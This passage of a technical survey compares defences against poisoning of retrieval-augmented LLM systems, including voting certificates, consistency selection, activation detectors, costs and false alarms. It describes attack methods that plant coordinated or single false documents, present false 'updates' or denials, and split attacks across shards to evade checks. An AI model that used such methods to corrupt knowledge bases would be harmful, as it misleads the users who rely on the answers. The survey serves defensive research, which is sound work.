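| TrustRAG | 5% | 68% |

The embedding-length filter looks for vectors of unusual length, but it had little to detect because the benchmark ranked documents by cosine similarity, which ignores length. InstructRAG has the model explain how the documents support its answer, and AstuteRAG combines the documents with the model's internal knowledge. Both were much better at stopping attacks meant to make the model refuse to answer. Voting across documents reduced the success of *PoisonedRAG* to 31%.

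TrustRAG was clearly the best at reducing attack success, but it also reduced accuracy. On HotpotQA, the system answered 92% of the target questions correctly with no attack and no defence, but only 56% to 61% with TrustRAG under the targeted attacks. Zhang and colleagues found in the logs that TrustRAG's first stage often removed all five documents even when all were genuine. Zhou and colleagues' own figures show a smaller loss. With BGE embeddings and no attack, the first stage kept 67% to 88% of genuine documents, depending on the collection.

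Some systems resisted attacks without any detector. FLARE, which drafts an answer first and retrieves documents only when the model seems unsure, resisted them well because it often skipped retrieval. This helps with questions the model can answer from memory, but a question about the refund deadline would still require retrieval. Attacks also became less effective in conversations, where the system rewrote the user's last question using earlier turns, so the planted text matched the query less closely.

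The benchmark's first version dates from May 2025, before the attack by Yang and colleagues, so TrustRAG's 5% looks optimistic. Its default system had no reranker, so the benchmark probably overstated the danger of older attacks to systems that have one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much more resistant than the other nine models tested, but all ten are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

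### When every retrieved document is hostile

If the attacker fills the whole top ten, a detector that only compares those documents with each other has no genuine text to compare them against. Ten planted texts that agree on a three-day deadline may have much the same geometry as ten genuine texts that agree on 30 days.

CoordGuard was less effective when the attacker planted more passages. With five passages retrieved, it cut attack success from 54.3% to 17.9% when the attacker planted three, but only from 55.7% to 38.3% when the attacker planted five. The normalisation probably contributes to this, because CoordGuard looks for pairs that are much closer than the typical pair in the same set. If every passage is planted, the typical pair is planted too, so some passages can be left out of the detected group and remain in the prompt.

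TrustRAG uses a fixed similarity threshold, so it can remove every document. With five planted texts, the system still answered 83% of the Natural Questions queries correctly. The planted texts made up nearly all the retrieved results, so most of those correct answers probably came from what the model learned in training. If a question is about a company's internal rules, the best the model could do after losing every document is say that it doesn't know.

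If retrieval returns no genuine passages, even a perfect filter can only leave the prompt with no passages. RAGDefender's 2% result does not cover this case, because at four planted passages to one genuine one, the filter still has a genuine passage to keep.

A reranker has an advantage here because it chooses from a longer list. If the attacker plants five documents and the system retrieves 100 candidates, at least 95 come from elsewhere. In Yang and colleagues' tests, *PoisonedRAG* documents filled an average of 91% of the top five places without a reranker and 24% with one. Documents from their own stronger attack filled 84% with the reranker. GRADA could also bring genuine documents back if it ranked a longer list and those documents scored higher than the attacker's group.

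The demand detector should recognise a complete takeover more easily than a partial one if the planted documents are new and target a rare question, because all ten results are then recent and nobody else retrieves them. After detecting the attack, the system still has no documents to answer from, so it needs to retrieve replacements.

After CoordGuard removed a group of documents, Li and colleagues filled the empty places with the next most relevant documents from a longer list. Among questions where the attack had originally succeeded, this raised the share of correct answers from 21% to 40% and lowered attack success from 12% to 8%. The setup favored replacement because they had inserted the planted passages only into the original shortlist, so the replacements came from ranks that contained no poison. When they forced the removed passages back among the candidates, choosing replacements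 by relevance brought the poison back. An attacker could cause the same problem by planting 20 documents when the system retrieves only the top ten, so the system would have to check the replacements as well.

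## Limiting what poisoned documents can do to the answer

The filters in the previous section must identify which retrieved documents are hostile. Other defences assume that a few are hostile and combine the evidence so that those few cannot determine the answer.

### Answering from each document separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. Their system, RobustRAG, keeps the retrieved documents apart so that a planted text is less likely to change how the model processes the others.

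1. It divides the retrieved documents into groups, which may contain only one document each.
2. It asks the language model to answer the question from each group alone, or to reply "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant.
3. It discards the "I don't know" replies and extracts keywords from the rest. A keyword counts once per reply, however often the reply repeats it.
4. It keeps the keywords that appear in enough replies.
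5. It gives the model the question and the surviving keywords, without the documents, and asks for a final answer.

Counting keywords lets the system recognise "30 days" and "Passengers can claim for 30 days" as the same answer. For longer texts, a second version combines the model's predictions one token at a time. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities the model assigns from each group, so one poisoned group can add at most 1 to any token's total. If no token has a clear lead, the system uses the token the model would choose without any documents.

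### A voting certificate for ten documents

A certificate is a proof that an attacker cannot change the answer, whatever the planted texts contain. The simplest case is a multiple-choice question in which each document counts as one vote.

Suppose the system retrieves *k* documents and *h* of them are hostile. Among the genuine documents, the most popular answer has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*. The hostile documents can add at most *h* votes to the runner-up, and they cannot take any away from the leader. The leader is therefore certain to win if

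$$a-b>h$$

The lead cannot exceed the number of genuine documents, *k* − *h*. A certificate is therefore possible only if *k* − *h* is greater than *h*, meaning fewer than half of the documents are hostile.

| Hostile documents out of ten | Genuine documents | Lead needed | Largest possible lead | Can a certificate exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 8 | yes |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | no |
| 10 | 0 | 11 | 0 | no |

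If two of the ten retrieved documents are hostile and the genuine ones vote six to two, the majority answer is safe, because the attacker can only narrow the vote to six to four. If five are hostile, even unanimous genuine documents can only tie. If all ten are hostile, as in Pathak and Sharma's complete takeover, the attacker's answer wins ten to nil. Against the batch tests, their attacker still kept an average of 4.5 places, which is above the limit of four that voting can tolerate.

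Documents that don't answer the question don't add to the lead. If only the ferry company's refund policy and one help page mention the deadline, the lead is two, and the certificate covers only one hostile document. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that once hostile documents outnumber useful ones, even a person relying on the documents alone could not answer reliably.

The keyword version needs a longer calculation. Keywords with enough genuine votes are kept whatever the attacker does, and those with very few are dropped, so the attacker controls only the ones in between. The certification procedure tries every combination of these, generates an answer for each and records the worst. If there are more than 15 such keywords, it treats the question as unprotected.

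This procedure requires knowing which documents are genuine and what the correct answer is. An operator can therefore use it to measure protection on a test set, but not to determine whether the answer to a passenger's question is safe.

On RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and an ordinary system answered 69%. The certificate covered 38% of the questions. RobustRAG reduced the success rates of two published kinds of attack from over 90% to about 10%. The evaluation focused on small numbers of hostile documents, such as one in ten, because an attacker is unlikely to control most of a search engine's top results. That assumption is reasonable for popular web searches, but less so for a question that a company's knowledge base barely covers.

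### PRA-RAG and combinations of documents

Producing a separate answer from every document is slow. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that work by comparing embeddings. By default, it retrieves eight documents and does the following.

1. It forms every combination of three documents, which gives 56 combinations.
2. It represents each combination by joining the three documents' embeddings end to end.
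3. For each combination, it measures how wide a circle around it would have to be to contain more than half of all the combinations. It selects the one with the smallest circle.
4. It averages the embeddings of the three selected documents, giving more weight to those closer to the question, and passes the average to the language model.

The method relies on most combinations being free of planted text. With *K* documents, *h* of them hostile, and combinations of size *n*, the condition is

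$$\binom{K-h}{n}>\frac12\binom{K}{n}$$

This is much stricter than requiring most documents to be genuine, because one planted document contaminates every combination that includes it.

| Documents retrieved | Hostile | Combinations of three | Free of planted text | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 56 | 35 (63%) | yes |
| 8 | 2 | 56 | 20 (36%) | no |
| 10 | 1 | 120 | 84 (70%) | yes |
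| 10 | 2 | 120 | 56 (47%) | no |
| 20 | 4 | 1,140 | 560 (49%) | no |

With ten documents, PRA-RAG's guarantee therefore fails at two hostile ones, while simple voting can tolerate up to four.

The guarantee limits the angle by which planted documents can shift the selected embedding, but it does not ensure that the answer will stay the same. Under attack, the limits in the main tests averaged between 48 and 134 degrees out of a possible 180, depending on the model, the questions and the attack. These limits are large enough to allow a different answer.

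Tan and colleagues also assume a gap between clean and contaminated combinations in the embedding space. They concede that without this gap, no geometric method can guarantee that the selected combination is clean. An attacker who scatters documents to resemble genuine results, as in Pathak and Sharma's attack, would try to close the gap.

The measured results are much better than the guarantee. The table covers Natural Questions, with one *PoisonedRAG* text among eight documents.

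| Model and defence | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 61% | 26% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 67% | 66% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B, PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% |
| Vicuna-7B, none | 67% | 31% | 45% |
| Vicuna-7B, RobustRAG | 48% | 40% | 8% |
| Vicuna-7B, PRA-RAG | 53% | 49% | 1% |

PRA-RAG lowered attack success further than RobustRAG, but RobustRAG gave more correct answers with Mistral. Both lost many correct answers with Vicuna when there was no attack. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question and RobustRAG about 27. In another test, with 4 poisoned documents out of 20, attack success stayed at or below 3%, even though the guarantee no longer applied. This suggests the poisoned documents were easy to separate from the genuine ones, which might not be true of documents written to avoid detection.

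### Choosing a consistent set, with a memory

*RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, ICML) looks for a set of documents whose answers agree. It gets an answer from each document separately, as RobustRAG does, and discards uninformative answers. A second model then estimates how strongly the answers in each pair support or contradict each other.

Let *y<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the system keeps document *i* and 0 if it removes it. RADAR chooses the labels that minimise

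$$E(y)=\sum_i\bigl[y_iF_i+(1-y_i)S_i\bigr]+\sum_{i<j}M_{ij}\,\lvert y_i-y_j\rvert$$

*S<sub>i</sub>* is the penalty for removing document *i*, which is high if the document ranks near the top and its answer agrees with other well-supported answers. *F<sub>i</sub>* is the penalty for keeping document *i*, which rises if the document contradicts those answers. *M<sub>ij</sub>* is the penalty for keeping only one of documents *i* and *j* when they agree.

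Suppose two documents give a deadline of 30 days, one gives three days, and the scoring model rates every pair correctly. Keeping the first two and removing the third has a penalty of 0, while keeping all three has a penalty of 1. If the two that agree are planted, the choice with the lowest penalty is to remove the genuine document.

RADAR finds the minimum by turning the documents into a network and looking for the set of links with the lowest total weight that separates "keep" from "remove". This is the minimum-cut problem, which computers can solve exactly and quickly. RADAR is guaranteed only to find the minimum, and the example shows that the resulting choice of documents can be wrong.

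For questions that users ask repeatedly, RADAR also remembers its previous answer and treats it as an extra document. Let *π* be how well the earlier documents supported that answer, and *L* how well the new ones do. The updated belief is

$$\frac{\pi L}{\pi L+(1-\pi)(1-L)}$$

If *π* is 0.9 and ten planted texts reduce *L* to 0.02, the belief falls to 0.16. A real policy change could produce the same figures, so a memory that adapts quickly to such changes will also adapt quickly to a complete takeover by planted texts.

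Chen and colleagues tested the version without memory on RealtimeQA, with one poisoned text as the first of ten documents. ReliabilityRAG, an earlier method, also selects consistent documents.

| Defence | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack | Attack success | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 38% | 57% | 2 |
| AstuteRAG | 35% | 21% | 15% | 6 |
| RobustRAG | 69% | 62% | 13% | 21 |
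| ReliabilityRAG | 75% | 70% | 14% | 21 |
| RADAR | 75% | 70% | 11% | 21 |

RADAR lost no accuracy when there was no attack, but its advantage over ReliabilityRAG was small. Memory made a bigger difference on 500 questions whose answers changed over the years. With no attack, RADAR answered 74% of these correctly with memory and 54% without it.

RADAR was much less effective when there were more hostile documents. In tests with hidden instructions instead of false claims, attacks succeeded 11% of the time with one hostile document out of ten and 30% of the time with two. Three hostile documents at the top of a list of 50 also succeeded 30% of the time, although the other 47 were genuine. RADAR favours highly ranked documents and discards those with no useful answer, so the genuine documents that influenced the result may have had a much smaller majority than 47 to 3.

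One failure that Chen and colleagues describe involved no clear hostile majority. The 2021 Nobel Peace Prize went to Maria Ressa and Dmitry Muratov, but many documents described the winners so unclearly that the model extracted only Ressa's name. RADAR then removed the complete answer as the minority view.

### Leaving out one document

A defence can also remove each document in turn to see how much the answer depends on it. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) combines this test with a retriever trained to rank poisoned texts lower. An unrelated perplexity-based defence by Cheng and colleagues (2025) is also called RAGuard.

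The 2026 system answers the question once with all *k* documents and then *k* more times, leaving out a different document each time. It gives document *i* the score

$$A_i=(1-s_i)+\lambda\max(0,\Delta H_i)$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without the document. *ΔH<sub>i</sub>* is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the document is missing, and *λ* is 0.5. The system removes the document with the highest score.

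In tests on Natural Questions, this defence reduced attack success to zero, but the attacks had succeeded only 3% to 10% of the time without it. The poisoned texts were simple rewrites of genuine documents, and at most one of the five retrieved texts was poisoned. Even without poisoning, the standard retriever found the right document for only 28% of questions. The result is therefore weak evidence that the defence would work against stronger attacks.

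If all ten retrieved texts give a deadline of three days, removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, so every *s<sub>i</sub>* is close to 1, every *ΔH<sub>i</sub>* is close to 0, and no document stands out. The test is designed to detect a document that is necessary for the answer, but in a coordinated attack each planted text may be sufficient on its own.

The result could be even worse with nine planted texts and one genuine policy. Suppose the model's uncertainty is 0.90 with all ten documents, 0.88 without one of the planted texts and 0.30 without the policy. If the answer is "three days" in every case, that planted text scores 0.01 and the policy scores 0.30, so the system removes the policy.

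Kumar and colleagues call their single-pass test "structurally blind" to coordinated poisoning. They propose removing the highest-scoring document and repeating the test, but report no results for this method. Repeating the test could expose the second of two planted texts once the first is gone, but if there were nine, the other eight would still agree after the first removal. Testing every pair among ten documents would require 45 extra answers and could still miss a group of three.

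The test can also remove a genuine document when there is no attack. If only the refund policy mentions the deadline, leaving that document out changes the answer from "30 days" to "I don't know". Kumar and colleagues list documents that contain a unique fact among their likely false positives.

### Reading the model's internal activity

The defences so far compare documents or answers, but *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) uses activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes a prompt. The researchers ran known attacks, recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt in every layer, and trained a network on them to separate correct answers from poisoned ones. To classify a new answer, RevPRAG finds the most similar activations among 100 labelled examples.

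Across five models and three question collections, RevPRAG detected 97% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7% of correct ones. It takes about two milliseconds and needs no extra answers from the model. Its recall stayed above 96% whether one or all five of the retrieved texts were planted. This is an important advantage over voting, which needs genuine documents to outnumber hostile ones.

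It is less clear what the detector has learned. The test questions were mostly about public facts, so the activations may partly reflect a conflict between the documents and the model's training data. A company's private refund deadline would create no such conflict, because the training data would not include it. The detector may also have learned the style of the planted texts, which came from three older attacks.

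RevPRAG needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with models that an operator can reach only through a commercial service. It also needs labelled examples of poisoning, and Tan and colleagues suggest retraining it on new attacks as they appear. Attackers have since found different ways to present a false claim, so a detector trained on the 2024 examples would also need new tests. The models RevPRAG was tested on, from GPT2-XL to Llama 3 8B, are now old.

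### When one document is enough

Voting depends on hostile documents being in the minority, which is normally the case when an attacker has only one. Single-document attacks should therefore be the easiest for query-time defences to contain.

CorruptRAG (2025) presents the correct answer as out of date and the false one as its replacement. The attack in *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) more directly states the correct answer, calls it a mistake and gives a reason to prefer the false one. Without the denial, average success on Natural Questions fell from 79% to 59%.

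They tested five single-document attacks against five defences, with five retrieved documents. The table shows attack success on Natural Questions for an older open model and a newer commercial one.

| Defence | CorruptRAG, Mistral-7B | CorruptRAG, GPT-5.2 | DenialRAG, Mistral-7B | DenialRAG, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 82% | 89% | 69% |
| Reword the question | 72% | 79% | 78% | 55% |
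| InstructRAG | 74% | 20% | 86% | 19% |
| TrustRAG | 70% | 72% | 53% | 36% |
| AstuteRAG | 51% | 4% | 77% | 8% |
| RobustRAG | 16% | 20% | 17% | 15% |

RobustRAG gave the most consistent protection, but 3% to 44% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the model and question collection. For a given model and collection, the failure rate barely varied with the attack used. This suggests that answering from each text separately prevents a planted text from discrediting the others, and that the remaining failures have another cause.

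The most likely cause is that too few genuine documents produce useful answers. RobustRAG did worst on HotpotQA, where a question often needs facts from two documents. Neither document can answer it alone, so both may produce "I don't know", leaving the planted text with the only vote. The scoring may also inflate the figures, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted any reply containing the false answer as a successful attack.

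PRA-RAG limited CorruptRAG to between 0% and 6% across six models, with one hostile document among eight. This shows that some query-time defences can nearly eliminate a single-document attack in the conditions they were designed for. It doesn't prove that PRA-RAG is better than RobustRAG, because the two studies used different questions and scoring.

More advanced models reduced the success of some attacks more than others. DenialRAG's average success rate fell from 84% on cheaper models to 53% on more advanced ones, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 77% to 65%. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model can use its own knowledge to reject a false denial but has more trouble rejecting a claim that the facts have changed. A false update is particularly plausible for refund rules, since companies do change them.

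The planted text in *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the false update into a story about invented events that supposedly overturned the old answer, then cites several authorities in support of the new one. The attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions across three collections and four small models. It matched the best earlier attack or beat it by up to 11 percentage points.

Those rates probably overstate the danger to a large system. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues searched only 115 to 127 genuine passages for 100 questions, so the planted text often competed with few relevant passages. They did not test any of the defences in this section. Still, all three attacks show that waiting until query time to act does not contain poisoning if the system then relies on whichever document gives the best explanation.

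### What more evidence and more caution cost

Retrieving 50 documents instead of 10 raises the number of poisoned ones that voting can tolerate from 4 to 24, but this helps only if the extra documents answer the question. When Chen and colleagues made this change on RealtimeQA, with one poisoned text ranked first, attack success fell from 11% to 7% for RADAR but rose from 13% to 20% for RobustRAG. RADAR's time per question rose from 21 to 87 seconds.

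Agreement among independent sources is stronger evidence than a count of documents, but giving each source one vote has the same weakness as a quota, since one attacker can pose as several sources. Requiring agreement would also block many correct answers that appear in only one place, such as a refund deadline that a company publishes on a single page.

Using the model's own knowledge gives the attacker less influence, but it can also greatly reduce accuracy. AstuteRAG, which checks the documents against that knowledge, cut accuracy on RealtimeQA from 75% to 35% when there was no attack. On biographies drawn from Wikipedia, however, it scored 88 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 77 for the undefended system. Under attack on RealtimeQA, it gave the attacker's answer only 15% of the time, but it was right only 21% of the time and refused or made other mistakes the remaining 64%.

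A system can also abstain when the vote is too close. To protect against two hostile documents out of ten, it could answer only if the leading answer is more than two votes ahead. Removing the votes of two or fewer hostile documents then cannot change the leader. The table applies this rule to the refund deadline.

| Retrieved documents | Lead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 genuine with the deadline, 2 planted | 6 | answers "30 days" |
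| 2 genuine with the deadline, 8 genuine without it | 2 | abstains, with no attack |
| 2 genuine with the deadline, 5 genuine without it, 3 planted | 1 | abstains |
| 10 planted | 10 | answers "three days" |

In the second row, the threshold makes the system withhold a correct answer because too few documents support it. A lower threshold would restore that answer but protect against fewer hostile documents. No threshold helps in the last row, because ten planted texts that agree give the false answer the largest possible lead.

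## What each point of defence costs and covers

An ingestion filter runs once per document, while a query-time defence runs again for every question. Most services answer far more questions than they take in documents, so a query-time check can use far more compute per day than an equally fast ingestion filter. The two defences also need different information, and the people who could run one often can't run the other.

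| Defence | Information it uses | Attacks it can catch | Attacks it misses | When the cost arises | Who must control the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub gate | A new document's embedding, sentinel queries | Hubs | Groups aimed at one question | Once per document | Owner of the index |
| Batch tests | Embeddings of documents that arrive together, sentinels | Tight groups | Scattered or slow groups | Once per document, plus a wait for the batch | Owner of the index, across all machines |
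| Text and claim checks | Wording, stored documents | Gibberish, contradictions of known facts | Fluent claims on barely covered subjects | Once per document, plus human review | Owner of the index |
| Provenance checks | Signatures, accounts | Outsiders, forgeries | Insiders, stolen or bulk-bought accounts | At set-up and for each new source | Owner of the index, with publishers' help |
| Re-checking and traceback | Stored documents, later queries, complaints | Hubs on new subjects, documents behind a reported error | Errors nobody reports, groups aimed at one question | After some users have received the documents | Owner of the index and the logs |
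| Demand monitor | Query log, arrival dates | New groups that hardly any other question retrieves | Popular targets, slow attacks, faked demand | Continuously | Operator of the search service |
| Comparison of retrieved documents | The question and its top-k | Tight groups near the question | Scattered groups, often single documents | Every query | Whoever assembles the prompt |
| Separate answers and voting | The question, the documents, trial answers | A hostile minority | A hostile majority | Every query, in extra model calls | Whoever calls the model |

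### Processing time

Pathak and Sharma report an overhead of about 3.1% for the hub gate and about 10% for the batch tests, but the batch tests are faster. The hub gate takes 0.90 milliseconds per document, which they compare with the full ingestion time of 29.3 milliseconds. The batch tests take 0.29 milliseconds, which they compare with only the 2.97 milliseconds needed to insert a document into the index, leaving out the 26.4 milliseconds for embedding. The hub gate would add 45% to the time for insertion alone, while the batch tests would add about 1% to the time for embedding and insertion together.

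If other machines do the embedding, the relevant comparison is between the hub gate and insertion. When eight threads on a laptop checked and inserted documents at once, the gate cut throughput by 29%, from 4,951 to 3,523 documents per second. Few knowledge bases receive documents that fast. As the index grew to a million documents, the time to score a document stayed roughly constant while insertion time rose from 1.4 to 6.2 milliseconds, so the gate's overhead relative to insertion should fall as a collection grows.

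Checks on retrieved documents can be quick. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that classifies network traffic by retrieving similar past records. The defence took about 5 milliseconds of a 1,912-millisecond query. The language model took 1,866 milliseconds, embedding took 35, and retrieval took about 5.

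The defence was fast but did little good against poisoning. Of its three checks, only one made a noticeable difference. It tested whether a record's label matched the group of records its embedding was closest to. With 10% of the knowledge base poisoned, the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.222 without a defence and 0.210 with all three checks. At 30%, the scores were 0.170 and 0.155. Apurba and colleagues explain that moving suspicious records down the ranking can also displace useful ones. Their headline "recovery" figures compare the defended system with its performance before the attack, so they do not show that the undefended system did slightly better under heavy poisoning.

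Defences that call the language model again take far longer to run. In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) timed several of these defences using Llama 3.1 8B and five retrieved documents.

| Defence | Model calls per question | Time relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| AstuteRAG | 2 | 1.6× |
| TrustRAG | 3 | 1.9–2.0× |
| InstructRAG | 1 | 2.0× |
| RobustRAG (separate answers) | 11 | 3.4× |
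| ShieldRAG | 9 | 4.6–4.9× |

The number of calls does not predict the delay well. InstructRAG makes one call but takes twice as long as an undefended system, probably because it writes out an explanation. RobustRAG makes 11 calls, but they are probably short.

These multiples also vary widely between studies. *RbFT* (2025), which trains a model to cope with faulty documents, reports 0.19 seconds per question for an undefended system, 1.21 for RobustRAG and 3.42 for AstuteRAG. RobustRAG therefore took more than six times as long as the undefended system and AstuteRAG almost 18 times as long, compared with 1.6 times in Wei and colleagues' test. In the RADAR experiments described earlier, RobustRAG took about ten times as long as no defence. Because the results differ so much, an operator should time a defence on its own hardware. RbFT's trained model ran at nearly the undefended speed, because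 training happens before anyone asks a question.

Grouping documents would reduce the number of trial answers RobustRAG needs, from ten to four for ten documents in groups of three. Xiang and colleagues found that larger groups also improved ordinary accuracy but weakened the guarantee, since one hostile document can spoil the answer from its whole group.

A defence that uses fewer tokens can take longer to run. *GuardRAG*, which removes suspicious clusters without extra model calls, used 408 tokens per question, compared with 1,466 for InstructRAG. But it took 7.7 seconds, while InstructRAG took 1.6. GuardRAG might therefore suit a company that pays a model provider by the token better than one whose customers are waiting for answers.

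This comparison of overhead assumes a service that receives 10,000 documents and a million questions a day. These volumes are invented, and the measurements come from different machines, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable.

| Defence | Measured extra time | Compared with | Extra running time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch tests | 0.29 ms per document | 2.97 ms to insert it | 3 seconds |
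| Hub gate | 0.90 ms per document | 29.3 ms to ingest it | 9 seconds |
| Checks in the intrusion-detection system | 5.3 ms per question | 1,912 ms to answer it | 1.5 hours |
| RobustRAG, as timed by Wei and colleagues | 944 ms per question | 398 ms to answer it undefended | 262 hours |

The table covers only processing. It leaves out reviewers' time and the loss of search quality when a hub rule removes documents that users need.

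### False alarms at a million questions a day

At the same invented volumes, a 1% false-positive rate produces about 100 false alarms a day at ingestion and about 10,000 at query time. Suppose also that attackers plant 10 documents a day, as in the first section, and that 100 of the day's questions retrieve planted text.

| | Ingestion filter | Query-time detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless items flagged at 1% | about 100 | about 10,000 |
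| Attacks present | 10 documents | 100 questions |
| Assumed recall | 90% | 100% |
| Attacks flagged | 9 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8% | 1% |

If a person needs two minutes to review each alarm, the ingestion filter creates a little over three hours of work a day and the query-time detector creates 333 hours. The ingestion figures assume an effective filter. Pathak and Sharma's best classifier had 4.2% recall against coordinated attacks. At that recall, the filter would catch one planted document every two or three days, and only 0.4% of its alarms would be real.

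An operator can reduce the query-time workload by grouping alarms that involve the same documents. The software can also act without a reviewer, for example by leaving suspicious documents out of one answer, but automatic action can block clean queries. In tests reported by *Cordon-MAS* (2026), TrustRAG blocked an average of 27% of clean queries and 12% of poisoned ones. The paper's own system let 5 of 241 attacks succeed but blocked 40% of clean queries.

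The query-time detector would need a false-positive rate of 0.01% to raise only 100 false alarms a day. Pathak and Sharma's demand detector flagged none of 714 harmless queries about new documents, but a true rate of 0.4% could also produce that result. Demonstrating a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless queries without a false alarm.

### Attacks split across machines

An attacker can escape the batch tests if each machine, or shard, tests only its own new documents and receives at most one planted document.

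The attacker may not need to choose the machines. If a system assigns documents at random to 100 machines, ten planted documents will all land on different machines 63% of the time.

The hub gate scores each document alone, so splitting a group doesn't affect it. But if it sets its thresholds using only one machine's documents, they will usually be too low, because the tenth-best match on one machine can't be better than the tenth-best match in the whole collection. The gate would then hold too many harmless documents.

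A central service could run the batch tests on arrivals from every machine. Bandwidth should rarely be an obstacle, since 10,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers take up about 41 megabytes. It is harder to ensure the service has received every machine's documents before it decides. Waiting for a slow machine delays detection, but going ahead without it leaves its documents out of the test. Pathak and Sharma leave this problem to future work.

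Query-time defences largely avoid this problem because a search normally merges the results from all the machines into one top-k list. If ten planted documents reach that list, the defence can compare them even if they came from different machines.

### Waiting for a batch

Batch tests need enough new documents to compare. The operator again has to choose between holding documents back until there are enough, which delays every update, and letting the system retrieve them before they are tested, which exposes users to any that are poisoned.

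If the service receives 10,000 documents a day and tests them hourly, each batch contains about 417. Documents held until the test wait half an hour on average. If the service instead makes them available immediately, and 100 questions a day retrieve planted text, about four users could receive that text in an hour. A daily batch would contain more evidence, but held documents would wait 12 hours on average, or 100 users could receive planted text if documents were available immediately.

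### What a demand monitor needs

Pathak and Sharma's demand monitor needs running records for each group of new documents, as well as the query log and arrival dates. They do not say how long an operator should keep the log or how much traffic the monitor needs.

Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Recording ten eight-byte document numbers for each of a million questions takes 80 megabytes each day, not counting the text of the questions.

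Privacy is harder, because people type names, booking numbers and medical details into support assistants. The monitor relies mainly on the number of different questions that retrieve a document. If the operator kept only that count and deleted the text, the monitor couldn't tell whether a later question was new or a rewording of an earlier one. Replacing each question with a code derived from its exact wording has the same drawback, and someone could recover short questions by guessing.

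Counting users instead of queries helps guard against faked demand, but it makes this worse because the operator has to keep some link between questions and users.

The log also has to cover the period in which a document counts as new. If that period is 30 days and the operator deletes queries after seven, a page that passengers used heavily in its first week may appear to have no demand by its third.

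Finally, the monitor needs enough traffic. Suppose one question in 1,000 concerns the company's new ferry route, and the monitor again clears a group of documents after five different questions. A service with a million questions a day would reach five in about seven minutes, but an internal assistant with 200 questions a day would take 25 days. On a quiet system, most new documents have no demand, so a lack of demand is weak evidence of an attack. Human review may be practical there instead, since a 1% false-positive rate on 200 questions produces only two false alarms a day.

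### Who can use which defence

A company that runs its own knowledge base, search software and model can use every defence in the first table. One that uses a model only through a commercial service can still filter documents and take a vote among trial answers, but it can't inspect the model's internal activity.

A company that buys search results from a web search provider has fewer options. It rarely controls what enters the index, so it can't run a hub gate or batch test. It also lacks the provider's full query log and may not know when a page first appeared. It can still exclude websites, rerank and compare the results, or answer from each page separately. The search provider controls the index and the log but not how its customers' models use the results.

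*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) was designed for web search and treats a page's rank as a sign of reliability. With 50 retrieved documents, its accuracy held up fairly well when up to 40% of them were hostile, while RobustRAG's fell much faster. But in that test the hostile documents were at the bottom of the ranking. Coordinated attackers aim for the top, where trusting the ranking would help them.

### Combining defences

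Every defence misses some attacks, so it makes sense to use several. Pathak and Sharma recommend a hub gate at ingestion and a demand monitor at query time, which complement each other. A hub is retrieved for many different queries, so the monitor may not distinguish it from a popular document, but the gate can catch it. A group of poisoned documents aimed at one obscure question passes the gate, but the monitor can flag it. Pathak and Sharma did not test the two together, and a group aimed at a popular question could pass both.

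How much a second defence adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when the misses are independent, and 10% when both filters miss the same attacks. Two filters that each flag 1% of harmless items may together flag up to 2%.

Some measured combinations show a gain. *GuardRAG*, for example, retrieves ten documents instead of five and then removes a suspicious cluster. The table covers HotpotQA with three planted documents per question.

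| Version | Correct under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Five documents, no filter | 22% | 76% |
| Ten documents, no filter | 26% | 74% |
| Five documents, filtered | 60% | 8% |
| Ten documents, filtered | 86% | 3% |

Extra documents alone hardly helped, because the planted ones were still in the prompt. Once the filter removed the planted documents, the extra ones gave the model more evidence to answer from.

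ShieldRAG has more steps. It discards documents whose word overlap with the question is unusually high or low, then gets a trial answer from each remaining document. It searches again for evidence on each trial answer, excluding the documents that produced those answers. Finally, it removes unsupported claims and answers the question using the remaining evidence and the model's own knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested ShieldRAG on Natural Questions with one component removed at a time, using five planted documents written by a mixture of methods.

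| Version | Correct under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30% | 64% |
| Complete ShieldRAG | 77% | 5% |
| Without the word-overlap filter | 70% | 12% |
| One trial answer from all documents together | 60% | 22% |
| Second search may reuse the first documents | 64% | 19% |
| Unsupported claims left in | 62% | 10% |
| Without the model's own knowledge | 68% | 14% |

Every component helped, and the later ones provided some protection when the first failed. In a separate test on HotpotQA, an attacker who knew the word-overlap filter rewrote the planted documents to pass it. The average number that got through rose from 1.07 to 2.27 out of five, but attack success rose only from 20% to 27%.

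Even so, the model answered 81% of the Natural Questions queries correctly without any documents, so under this attack the complete system did slightly worse than one that ignored the knowledge base. Ignoring the knowledge base is not an option for questions about a company's private rules. The second search used the same poisoned collection and still returned planted text for 58% of the questions.

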